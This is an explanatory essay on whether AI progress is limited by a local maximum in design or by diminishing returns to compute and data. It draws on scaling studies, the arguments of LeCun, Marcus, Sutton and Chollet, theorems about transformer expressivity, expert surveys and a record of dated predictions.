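# Local maximum or diminishing returns: how to tell what is limiting AI progress

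## The two claims and how they differ

Frontier AI systems, the most capable ones at a given date, have improved over the past decade partly because developers trained them with more computation and data, and partly because developers found better ways to build them. People have disputed for years whether that improvement is slowing down, and why it might be. Two explanations are most common. One is that the current approach, or paradigm (a family of AI systems that share a basic design and training method), is near the best it can reach, so further gains need a different approach. In optimisation terms, the field has reached a local maximum. The other is that the approach still works but each further gain takes more resources than the last, which economists call diminishing marginal returns.

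People often treat the two as one claim. In late 2024, TIME relayed reports that leading AI companies were getting diminishing returns from scaling (training ever larger models on ever more data). Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of scaling, told TIME that the reports suggested the field had finally "hit a wall". But a wall is a limit, and a quantity can grow forever with diminishing returns and have no limit. In *Stanford AI100 report*, Constantin (2026) summed up the latest findings of Stanford's hundred-year study of AI as scaling "hitting limits", which could mean either claim.

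Most of the argument concerns large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn mainly from text. Developers can spend computation on them at several points. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text and other data. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The finished model uses inference compute while it works on a task, such as when it writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Returns can fall at one of these points but not at another, which is one reason people describe the same year of progress so differently.

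### Design and resources

Let P(d, r) stand for performance, where d is a system's design (its architecture, training method and surrounding software) and r is the resources that go into it, such as compute, data and money.

Diminishing returns are a claim about r. If a developer keeps the design the same and adds resources in equal steps, P rises each time, but by less than the time before. Economists define the term more strictly, for one input while the others stay constant. This matters for AI because a developer who adds compute without data should expect returns to fall faster than one who adds both.

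In November 2024, the economist Scott Sumner used textbooks to illustrate on Econlib why additional data brings diminishing returns. Someone who has fully absorbed ten well-chosen economics textbooks already knows a good deal of economics, and Sumner doubted that a hundred more would even double that knowledge. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied in the comments that this was true but should not have been new to anyone in the field. Developers had measured the falling returns in detail, fitted power laws to them and used those laws to plan their models. "The returns have always diminished, right from the start," he wrote. He thought it would be news if returns fell faster than the fitted laws predicted. Sumner answered that his scepticism might have been correct for the wrong reason.

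The claim that AI is at a local maximum is about the design, d. It means that, at a given r, no neighbouring design performs better than the current one, but some more distant design would. In symbols, P(d′, r) ≤ P(d, r) for every neighbour d′, while P(d\*, r) > P(d, r) for some more distant d\*.

Neither claim implies the other. A design can have steeply falling returns to compute and still improve every month through small adjustments, so it is not at a local maximum. A design can also be at a local maximum without having diminishing returns. For example, suppose that with r units of resources, one design's performance equals r and a distant design's equals 2r, and that every small change to the first design makes it worse. The first design is then at a local maximum, but each unit of resources still adds as much performance as the one before.

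A ceiling, also called an asymptote, is the level that performance approaches but does not pass however much r grows. A ceiling is not enough to show that a design is at a local maximum, for two reasons. Ordinary adjustments to the design might raise the ceiling, in which case developers have not yet reached a local maximum. Or the task itself might set the ceiling, in which case no design could beat it. Nobody can call fair coin tosses correctly more than half the time on average, and text is also partly unpredictable. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares kinds of language model after subtracting from the prediction error a component of 1.9 that it treats as irreducible. If that is right, no other design could improve on a system whose error had fallen to that level.

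### What counts as a small change

Whether a design is at a local maximum depends on which other designs count as its neighbours. Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, applied this idea to evolution. A genotype of 100,000 DNA positions, each with four possible bases, has 300,000 neighbours that differ from it by one mutation, and it is a local optimum if it is fitter than all of them. The paper also applies the idea to the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through N cities. If a step swaps two cities, each route has N(N − 1)/2 neighbours. If a step can rearrange four cities, the possible routes are the same but each has different neighbours, so a local optimum under the old rule may no longer be one.

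For AI, a neighbouring design is one that developers would reach by a small change in the ordinary course of their work, such as a different optimiser or a cleaner mix of training data. The definition is loose, and research habits can widen or narrow it. *Study of 7.2 million papers* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a preprint by Lu, Bao and colleagues, who examined computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. Their results suggest that major AI breakthroughs draw researchers towards the winning approach and reduce the range of other ideas. As Popular AI rightly notes, this is a hypothesis about how people do research, not evidence that current architectures have reached a technical ceiling.

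Mabrok (2026), in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge*, formally defined the trap for science as a whole. He gives each framework f a cost C(f), which combines what the framework fails to predict, how hard it is to calculate with and how much it obscures. Science is in a "local minimum trap" (a minimum, because he counts costs) if the gradient of C at the present framework is about zero while C is lower at some distant framework. Researchers can check the gradient by trying small modifications, but they can't confirm that the better framework exists until somebody finds it. Mabrok's most detailed case is turbulence, where he suggests that progress is slow partly because researchers use continuous equations to describe a fluid made of separate molecules. The usual view is that turbulence is just very hard. Slow progress alone doesn't show which explanation is right, in turbulence or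 in AI.

A stall is hard to interpret even in a small search where researchers can look at every step. *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (2026) studies language models that propose solutions, such as pieces of code, receive a score and try again. When the scores stop rising, the model may have exhausted the possibilities, or it may be stuck on the principles that produced its early successes. The paper found that these principles often stop changing while the proposals still differ on the surface. By analogy, a steady flow of new model variants is weak evidence that AI developers are still exploring.

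Research effort has to be treated separately from other resources because it works by changing d. Its returns can also diminish, with researchers finding smaller improvements each year. At an exact local maximum, research into small changes to d has zero returns, but research into bigger changes may have large returns.

### Two designs in numbers

In an invented example, design 1 has loss 0.30 + 0.70/r^0.5, and design 2 has loss 1.2/r^0.2. Loss measures error, so lower is better.

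| Resources r | Loss of design 1 | Loss of design 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 10,000 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Both designs show diminishing returns. The first hundredfold increase in resources reduces design 1's loss by 0.63, and the next reduces it by only 0.06. For design 2, the reductions are 0.72 and 0.29. But design 1's loss can never fall below 0.30, whereas design 2's can approach zero, because every hundredfold increase removes about 60% of the remaining loss. The curves cross near r = 670, so a developer who tested both designs at r = 100 would reasonably choose design 1 but would have the worse system at r = 10,000.

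The formula alone is not enough to tell whether design 1 is at a local maximum. At r = 10,000 nearly all the remaining loss is the constant 0.30, so the answer depends on whether small changes to the design lower that constant. If better data lowers it to 0.25 and a better optimiser lowers it to 0.20, design 1 has a limit that developers keep improving, and it is not at a local maximum. If every small change leaves the constant at 0.30 or raises it, design 1 is at a local maximum, because design 2 is better but small changes don't lead to it.

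The limit is also hard to detect from early results. A pure power law, with no limit above zero, can fit the first two results for design 1, 1.00 and 0.37, but it predicts a loss of 0.14 at r = 10,000, where the true loss is 0.31.

Gundlach and colleagues found a partial counterpart in real systems when they trained small transformers, the architecture behind present language models, and small LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one piece at a time. The transformer's loss fell with a steeper exponent, so its advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss threshold and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When the researchers removed a set of post-2017 improvements from the transformer, the exponent barely changed. The ordinary improvements they tested therefore reduced the compute needed by a roughly constant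 factor, while the change of architecture altered the exponent.

The models were tiny, with at most about 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings for the LSTM might shrink the gap. Their curves also don't cross as the invented ones do. Gundlach and colleagues do raise the possibility of algorithms that perform worse at small scale but would perform better if scaled up, which is true of design 2.

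*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the distinction in terms of a straight line that relates capability to the logarithm of training compute. An improvement that shifts the whole line up helps every budget equally, and one that makes the line steeper helps large budgets more. (The straight line already contains diminishing returns, since each equal step up costs ten times the compute of the step before if the steps are a factor of ten apart.)

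### Two lookalikes

Progress can flatten for reasons that concern neither the shape of the returns nor the position of the design.

One is scarce inputs. If compute, data, power or money stops growing, P stops growing for a given design, even though another unit of resources would add as much as expected. Capability flattens when plotted against time, but not when plotted against resources. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) starts from the conventional model C = A·T, in which capability C is the product of algorithmic quality A and training compute T, so better algorithms help even if compute stands still. It then considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while T is larger than A. If compute is fixed in this model, capability stagnates at T² once A reaches T, however much algorithms improve. Observers would see new ideas fail one after another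 and might well conclude that the approach had peaked, even though more chips would restart progress.

It is uncertain how close the real world is to that extreme. Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains depend on scale, which suggests it may be close, and they warn that limits on compute could slow algorithmic progress too. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they were scaling up at the time. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for other kinds of algorithms.

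The other lookalike is a test that has run out of hard questions. P can be observed only through scores, which cannot exceed 100%. An older estimate from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, was that raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million would lift the pass rate of AI-written programs from about 65% to about 75%. A billion dollars would buy about 80%, and a trillion about 90%. CSET called these sharply diminishing returns, and in percentage points per dollar they are. But the failure rate falls from about 35% to 25%, then 20%, then 10%. After the first step, each tenfold increase in spending cuts failures by about a fifth, with no sign of tailing off. Record pass rates had already exceeded the estimates because people had found more inventive ways to use existing models. That was a gain in d, which a projection of r could not include.

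Tests can mislead in the other direction too. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the futurist Ramez Naam compared forecasts based on benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He compared time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes with a stated probability. He found that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from the benchmark predicted. One cause he suggests is that benchmarks favour tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier. Four months is a short record, but the comparison shows that conclusions about P depend on which measure of it is used.

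Gwern's comment on Econlib shows how many explanations one disappointing model leaves open, only some of which would be bad news for the approach. The model was OpenAI's Orion, which had reportedly fallen short of expectations. The training run may have failed for technical reasons, or the model may have learned less than the scaling law predicted. It may have had only ten times its predecessor's compute instead of a hundred, in which case the problem would be scarce inputs. Or it may have predicted text as well as planned without improving on benchmarks, or done well on benchmarks without impressing users.

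### How widely to draw the approach

Whether a design change counts as small also depends on what people mean by "the approach". Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* arranges the field's history as a family tree: neural networks (1950s), the multi-layer perceptron (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained with human feedback (2022), and models that reason at length when used (2024). Each branch is part of the one before it, so a system can leave one approach and still belong to a wider one.

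Suppose that returns to pretraining fall and developers make up the difference with RL and inference compute. The same facts can be described differently depending on what counts as the approach. If the approach is pretraining alone, it has fallen short and other methods have taken over. If it is language models, developers have made an ordinary improvement to the same networks. On the widest of the three readings, deep learning, even replacing the transformer with another neural network would be a step within the approach.

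Prominent sceptics differ on whether deep learning alone will be enough to produce AI with general human-level ability. According to Astral Codex Ten, the computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks the first such AI may well come from deep learning but not from language models, whereas Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. Evidence that language models had peaked would support both views, so it would not show which is right.

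Measured algorithmic progress also depends on the baseline, so a forecaster could report rapid progress or none from the same models. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, which use only part of the network for each input. The efficiency of this series grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of ordinary transformers, a growth rate of zero.

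Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that inference compute used to run many copies of a model in parallel is another input with diminishing returns. More agents get through many problems faster, he says, but on harder problems the gains shrink quickly and may stop altogether. If he is right, there is a limit to what copies of a given model can do together. The next model could still be better, but it would have its own limit.

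### What follows for developers and forecasters

A developer who faces diminishing returns should keep buying resources as long as the next gain is worth its price, and should compare that price with the cost of a better design. At a local maximum, small design changes don't help, so the developer should spend the money on very different designs. If performance at that maximum also has a ceiling, extra compute is wasted too. If inputs are scarce, the developer needs more power stations and chips, and methods that use fewer inputs. If the test can no longer register progress, the developer needs a harder one.

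Economic models of search help explain why a successful company might be slow to try technologies very different from its own. *Optimal Search on a Technology Landscape*, by Kauffman, Lobo and Macready, models firms whose current technology guides what they try next. *Landscapes* (Lobo and Macready, 1999) finds that a firm with a poor or average technology does best to search far from it, but should search nearby once it has found improvements. Staying close to what works is then rational for the firm. It also makes the starting point matter, as in the model in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, where an organisation's starting position influences which peak it finds.

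Diminishing returns don't necessarily slow progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If design 2's compute grew at that rate, its loss would fall by about a quarter every year indefinitely, even though each unit of compute would reduce the loss by less than the one before. Progress slows when growth in resources slows, so a forecast depends on budgets and power supplies as much as on the curve.

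If AI is at a local maximum, predicting progress requires a forecast of when a better design will turn up, and there is little evidence to base one on. Astral Codex Ten uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it already has. Its figures match the formula t/(t + s) for the chance of going another s years without a comparable breakthrough after t years without one. Nine years after the transformer, this gives a one-in-four chance of an equally large advance within three years. Sixteen years after deep learning, it gives the same chance of an advance as large as that one within about five years. The formula expresses ignorance and contains no information about AI, but it does count against assuming that "needs a new paradigm" means "decades away".

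Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* applies the same rule to the trend itself. Every growth curve eventually flattens, as airspeed records did with each generation of engine, but predicting when requires a model of the process behind the growth. Without such a model, a trend that has lasted seven years has about a 22% chance of ending within the next two.

Astral Codex Ten goes further and expects any wall to last only a few months, until laboratories try their existing proposals and resume scaling. This assumes that a good distant design is among those proposals and that a quick trial would reveal it. The second assumption is doubtful if the best designs look mediocre until someone spends heavily on them, as with Design 2, which would fail every trial below r = 670.

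## Arguments about language models, and expert surveys

Several well-known researchers believe that a better design exists and that they know roughly where to look for it. Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus, Richard Sutton and François Chollet have each argued that language models won't reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly the full range of human intellectual ability) however far developers scale them. They give different reasons, which have different implications for a developer who keeps spending.

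All four repeat part of an older complaint. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, objected to the assumption that every improvement in a program is a step along a continuum that ends in human intelligence. He called this the first-step fallacy in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). Borrowing a comparison from his brother Stuart, an engineer, he likened it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was already on its way to the moon.

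The tree in Dreyfus's comparison is both a ceiling and a local maximum. It has a top, from which every small move leads down, and anyone who wants to build a rocket has to start on the ground. The comparison doesn't involve diminishing returns, since the last metre may be as easy to climb as the first. But it assumes that the goal can't be reached from the tree, which is disputed. Someone climbing towards a nest in the branches does get closer with every step. Dreyfus therefore showed only that past progress doesn't guarantee reaching the goal. To show that an approach will fail, a critic has to name what is missing and explain why scaling can't supply it.

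### Learning about the world from text

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks the missing thing is a model of the physical world. He told the Financial Times that language models are useful but constrained by language, according to Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026), and he called them a dead end on the way to superintelligence. Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble to give* sets out his favourite comparisons. A cat can judge a jump without having read a word, and a teenager learns the basics of driving in about 20 hours because he or she already knows what happens when a car meets a wall. (LeCun also argues that errors compound as a model writes one token after another.)

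LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A generative model learns by predicting raw data, such as the next word or the next pixel, and much of what a camera records is unpredictable detail. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* explains that JEPA first compresses the data into a more abstract state and then predicts that state, so it can ignore detail that doesn't matter. LeCun wants to add a second system that acts, learns from the consequences and plans by simulating several actions before choosing one. A robot using V-JEPA 2, an early version from Meta, moved objects it had never seen on command. So far such planning works only for fairly short, specific tasks.

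LeCun made different claims about the limits of language models in 2026. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that in March he described a ceiling, saying that language models would become still more useful for writing code but that this was "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". In June, at the VivaTech conference in Paris, he said that progress beyond current systems required new paradigms and that the industry had become a "monoculture", which is closer to describing a local maximum. At the same event, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he allowed that better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way", which would mean slower progress but no ceiling below the goal.

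The driving comparison is also better evidence that AI needs a lot of practice to learn than that its abilities have a ceiling. Transformer points out that Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, equal to hundreds of human lifetimes of driving, and billions more in simulation. It needed far more practice than a teenager does, but it can drive. Waymo's system also isn't a language model, so its need for so much data can't result from learning from text.

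### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, bases his case on an experiment he published in 1998 and described to Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path*. He trained small neural networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers as examples. The networks could copy some even numbers they hadn't seen before, but they failed systematically on odd numbers.

In a network of that kind, training changes the connections from an input in proportion to that input's value. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so the connections from the last digit never change, and the network learns to output 0 for that digit whatever the input is. Training it on a billion more even numbers would make no difference. That design has a true ceiling with those data, but a developer could remove it by adding some odd numbers to the training set, or by making the network apply one copying rule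 at every position. Both are small changes, so the design wasn't at a local maximum.

Marcus concludes more broadly that neural networks interpolate well between their training examples but extrapolate badly beyond them, and he thinks a 2024 paper by six Apple researchers found the same weakness in modern models. How much this limits a model trained on most of the internet depends on how much of the world is unlike any data developers can collect or generate. His argument implies rising costs where developers can collect more examples, and a limit on progress only for problems that stay unfamiliar whatever they collect.

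Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles to resist memorisation and test reasoning on unfamiliar tasks, made a similar case in June 2024. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Francois Chollet* (2024), he called a language model a "big interpolative memory" and said that enlarging the database of memorised programs doesn't increase a system's intelligence at all. By intelligence he means the ability to adapt to something new, as distinct from skill at a known task. On this view, scaling could improve skill for years with no sign of a limit while adaptation stayed flat, so scores on tests of the two should diverge.

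François Chollet has also said that OpenAI set back progress to AGI by five to ten years because language models drew money away from other ideas (Afifi-Sabet, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). In his view, then, funding is keeping researchers at a local maximum. His preferred alternative is to combine deep learning with program synthesis, in which a system searches for a short program that explains the examples it has been given.

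An advantage of Chollet's argument is that he named a result that would be evidence against current systems being stuck. When the ARC Prize Foundation released its ARC-AGI-3 test in spring 2026, leading models scored below 1%, and he said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. By September the foundation had verified a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its standard set-up.

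### "Wall" and "diminishing returns"

Marcus told Hoffmann that he coined the phrase "diminishing returns" for language models in a 2022 essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He said the essay explained why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI, and that people responded by pointing to the scaling laws. That was a strange reply because, as Gwern noted on Econlib, the scaling laws themselves measure diminishing returns. According to Stephan's article *KI-Kritiker Gary Marcus* in the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, Marcus thinks language models have technical limits that they will never pass, no matter how much data they have.

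"Local maximum" and "diminishing returns" can describe the same curve. Suppose a test has 80 familiar questions and 20 unfamiliar ones. A model starts with half the familiar ones right, and each round of scaling halves its remaining errors on them. If it never solves an unfamiliar question, its first five scores are 40, 60, 70, 75 and 77.5. The gains shrink each time, and the score never passes 80. The first three scores alone wouldn't reveal that ceiling, but scoring the unfamiliar questions separately would.

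Marcus's candidate for the component that doesn't improve is reliability. In May 2026 METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a time horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos, a model from Anthropic. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected that the model completed tasks of that length only half the time. At 80% success the curve had the same general shape but was much lower, and nobody had data for 95% or 99%. We would expect a lower curve with the same shape if higher reliability took more resources to achieve. If there were a ceiling on reliability, the high-reliability curve would flatten while the 50% curve kept rising.

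He was also more careful in that essay about why progress might slow. He listed shortages of energy and chips, limits to teaching models to the test, and problems that "may simply not be amenable to current approaches". Only the last would count against the approach itself. But his case for a remedy is a local-maximum argument. He told Hoffmann that there is a huge number of possible AI models and that "we're stuck in one corner". He proposes combining neural networks with classical AI, which manipulates explicit symbols and rules.

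### Learning from experience

Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his part in inventing reinforcement learning, thinks language models lack goals. He says a system makes discoveries by producing variations, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work. In his view, pure generative AI can produce variations but can't evaluate them, so it can't recognise a good new idea when it has one. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real* reports that he limits this criticism to "ordinary" generative AI, meaning models that don't evaluate their output as they run. He exempts AlphaProof, because its mathematical steps are formally checked, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, because programs can be tested.

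Those exemptions matter a great deal because Claude Code is a language model with tools and a way to test its work. If it is capable of "true discovery", as Sutton puts it, then the ceiling applies only to a narrow approach that frontier developers have already moved beyond. It is still unclear how far such systems can go in fields that have no automatic way to check answers.

In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Sutton argued that learning from human data had reached its limit. Jin (2026), in *强化学习之父* ("The father of reinforcement learning"), quotes him as saying that developers had used up many of the high-quality sources and that the paradigm can't generate new knowledge. More data would relieve the first problem, a scarce input, but wouldn't raise the ceiling described by the second. To address both, Sutton proposes an agent that produces its own data by acting in the world, so that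 the supply grows as the agent becomes more capable.

His other complaint is that models stop learning once training ends. A neural network stores information across all its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Training the network on something new overwrites those weights, so it can suddenly lose older knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* contrasts this with the brain, where the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and separately while the neocortex changes slowly. Developers avoid the problem by freezing the weights before release.

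Many researchers regard catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier learning as it is trained on new material, as the largest obstacle to general-purpose AI, but solving it may not require a very different design. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimated that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence and called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The cure would use ideas from continual backpropagation, a version of the ordinary training algorithm that repeatedly resets a small fraction of little-used units. If it works in large language models, it would be a modest change to how developers train them. Sutton wants to go much further, with agents that learn from their own experience from the start.

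Patel, who interviewed Sutton in September 2025, replied afterwards on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a resource can run out without having been a mistake. His example was fossil fuels, which aren't renewable but didn't put civilisation on a dead-end track. He also described imitation as a kind of reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, which places the two methods on one scale. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then to build successors on Sutton's principles. If he is right, a chain of workable steps leads from the present design to Sutton's, so the present design is not a local maximum. Sutton may still be right that his design is better, but that wouldn't mean the current approach has a ceiling. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, an otherwise exasperated review, accepts the claim that Sutton's design is better as a reasonable hypothesis.

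### Supposed limits and small additions

The opposing case is mostly a record of limits that were overcome. In July 2026, Transformer found "little hard evidence" that scaling would stop working soon, and attributed much of the doubt to a hunch that such a crude method couldn't produce superintelligence. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that better pretraining makes every later stage easier, because a model that starts out more capable makes fewer mistakes while it learns from its own attempts. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* contrasts this with Marcus's reply that scaling laws, like Moore's law about computer chips, are observations rather than laws of nature.

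To calm readers alarmed by Mythos, Marcus noted that it wasn't far off trend on a broader index of capabilities. This is some evidence against his own view, since his opponents would predict that models would still be on trend four years after "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". The trend alone doesn't settle much, because developers spent far more to stay on it, but if the limit on capabilities were just above the 2022 models, progress would have fallen below the trend by now.

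Developers removed several limits with additions that look small. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, began as a prompting technique, and developers later built it into the models. The ARC Prize Foundation expects the best ideas from harnesses, the software around a model, to be built into models too, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Marcus also credits recent progress largely to additions, namely code interpreters, verification and harnesses. He thinks these symbolic tools vindicate his hybrid approach.

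Both sides accept that scaled-up pretraining alone didn't produce the 2026 systems, but they disagree about how much the additions changed the design. Marcus counts a language model that runs code as a step into neurosymbolic AI, while most developers would call it a language model with a tool. The change was small by the test of ordinary work, since the same teams made it to the same networks within their usual release cycle. That is evidence against the view that language models, broadly defined, are at a local maximum, but it doesn't refute Marcus's claim about pure scaling.

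Some additions to a language model help much less than their scores suggest. With a harness written by hand for one ARC-AGI-3 game, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who wrote the harness had solved part of the problem, and their solution didn't transfer. An addition shows that a limit has moved only if it also works on tasks its makers didn't have in mind.

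### A proof about one design

None of the four critics has a theorem, but the theory of computation provides one for a narrower claim. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens at once, which makes it fast but leaves few steps in which one result can depend on another. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal studied transformers whose numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the input length n. They proved that anything such a transformer can compute in one pass can also be computed by a circuit family in the class TC⁰. These circuits have a constant number of layers however long the input is, and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of n.

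One example is the problem of working out where five cups end up after a list of n shuffles. The cups have only 120 possible arrangements, so a person can easily track them one shuffle at a time. A parallel machine can merge neighbouring shuffles in pairs, halving the list each round, so a thousand shuffles take 10 rounds and a million take 20. With this method, a network with a fixed number of layers can't complete enough rounds if the list is long enough. Most specialists believe that no constant-depth method can solve the problem, but nobody has proved it.

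If they are right, this is a ceiling in the full sense, because training the same fixed-depth network on more data won't help with arbitrarily long lists. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal then let the transformer write intermediate tokens and read them back before answering. If the number of steps is proportional to log n, the transformer gains little. If it is proportional to n, and a standard component is slightly generalised, the transformer can solve every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading its input once, including the cups problem. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

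A network that writes intermediate steps differs very little from one that doesn't, and often it is the same network with different instructions. But a proof of what a network can't do without intermediate steps doesn't apply when it writes them. The limit can therefore be overcome with more inference compute, at least one written token per shuffle in the simplest method. Extra layers also help. In the pairing method, doubling the number of layers squares the number of shuffles the network can handle.

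The theorems are about what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights. They don't guarantee that training will find that setting, so a model that writes out its steps may still lose track of the cups. But because of them, a critic who says "transformers can't do this" first has to specify whether the transformer may write anything down.

### What surveys asked

The most quoted survey comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. For the AAAI (2025) presidential panel, 24 experienced researchers examined 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and 475 people took part in a wider survey, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. In the survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Van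 der Weij reports in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* that 67% of respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies.

The survey did report this figure, but people often read too much into it. The whole survey had 475 participants, and fewer may have answered this question. The respondents were mostly from universities, and the survey predates most of the reasoning models and agents of 2025 and 2026. The question also covered all current approaches, whereas The Decoder's headline mentions only language models.

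The survey question can't separate the two claims. People would answer "unlikely" if they believed that language models have a ceiling, that a very different design is necessary, that scaling would work but at a price nobody will pay, or that the chips or the data will run out. "Scaling up" is also ambiguous, since some respondents will have imagined the same design with more compute, and others will have included the improvements developers make along the way.

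The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, instead asked its panel about timing in April and May 2026, and reported the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments). To count as AGI, AI had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also warned that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

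A date in the late 2040s is consistent with both slow, expensive progress along the present path and a long wait for a new idea. Sutton's views show how little a forecast date has to do with whether the present path is right. He thinks the industry is on the wrong path, but that the right one may be short. In IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, a 2025 interview, he gave a one-in-four chance of human-level AI within five years and even odds within fifteen. That puts his midpoint near 2040, earlier than the panel's, although the definitions differ.

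A survey could separate the claims with two questions: how much a named model would improve if its developer multiplied compute and data by a thousand and changed nothing else, and how much it would improve with compute unchanged if the developer could make only ordinary changes to the design. Expecting little improvement from the extra compute and data but a lot from ordinary design changes would mean steep diminishing returns, or a ceiling that ordinary work can raise. Expecting little from ordinary changes but much better performance from a very different design would mean a local maximum.

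### The record of predictions

Both camps have made predictions with dates.

| Prediction | Made by | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2025 | Elon Musk | Failed |
| No AGI in 2025 | Marcus | Held, on any demanding definition |
| AI agents about to start a "digital labor revolution" (early 2025) | Marc Benioff, head of Salesforce | Did not happen in 2025 |
| Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026 | Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | Model weights still frozen after training in July, by Transformer's account |
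| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Marcus | Open |
| No "country of geniuses in a data center" in 2027 | LeCun | Open |
| AGI "within the next couple years" (2026) | Brockman | Open |

The optimists' dates were too early. In *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, Newport describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu, and notes that no agents comparable to the programming ones appeared for other kinds of work that year. LeCun's prediction in the table criticizes a phrase used by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in 2024 that AI that powerful could come as early as 2026.

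Marcus has the best reported score, but he did the marking himself. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted as correct sixteen of the seventeen high-confidence forecasts he had made in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* (Marcus, 2025). Several of them concerned profits and regulation, which have no bearing on a technical limit. "No AGI this year" is also a weak test, because people who think scaling will work by 2035 would have made the same forecast. Whether that forecast was correct also depends on the definition of AGI. Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in 2026 that AGI had already arrived, but he had a modest definition in mind. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, answered a similar claim in the journal Nature by arguing that high benchmark scores are not the same as the flexibility the term stood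 for.

Predictions are informative when they name something that a language model will never do. In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too, and that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down. He predicted that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text wouldn't learn it. GPT-4 could answer such questions in March 2023. Some later training text may have discussed LeCun's example, but models also handle variations on it, so text evidently contains more about the physical world than he thought. The failed prediction doesn't refute his wider argument about planning and action, but it is a reason to be cautious about any list of things that scaling can't teach.

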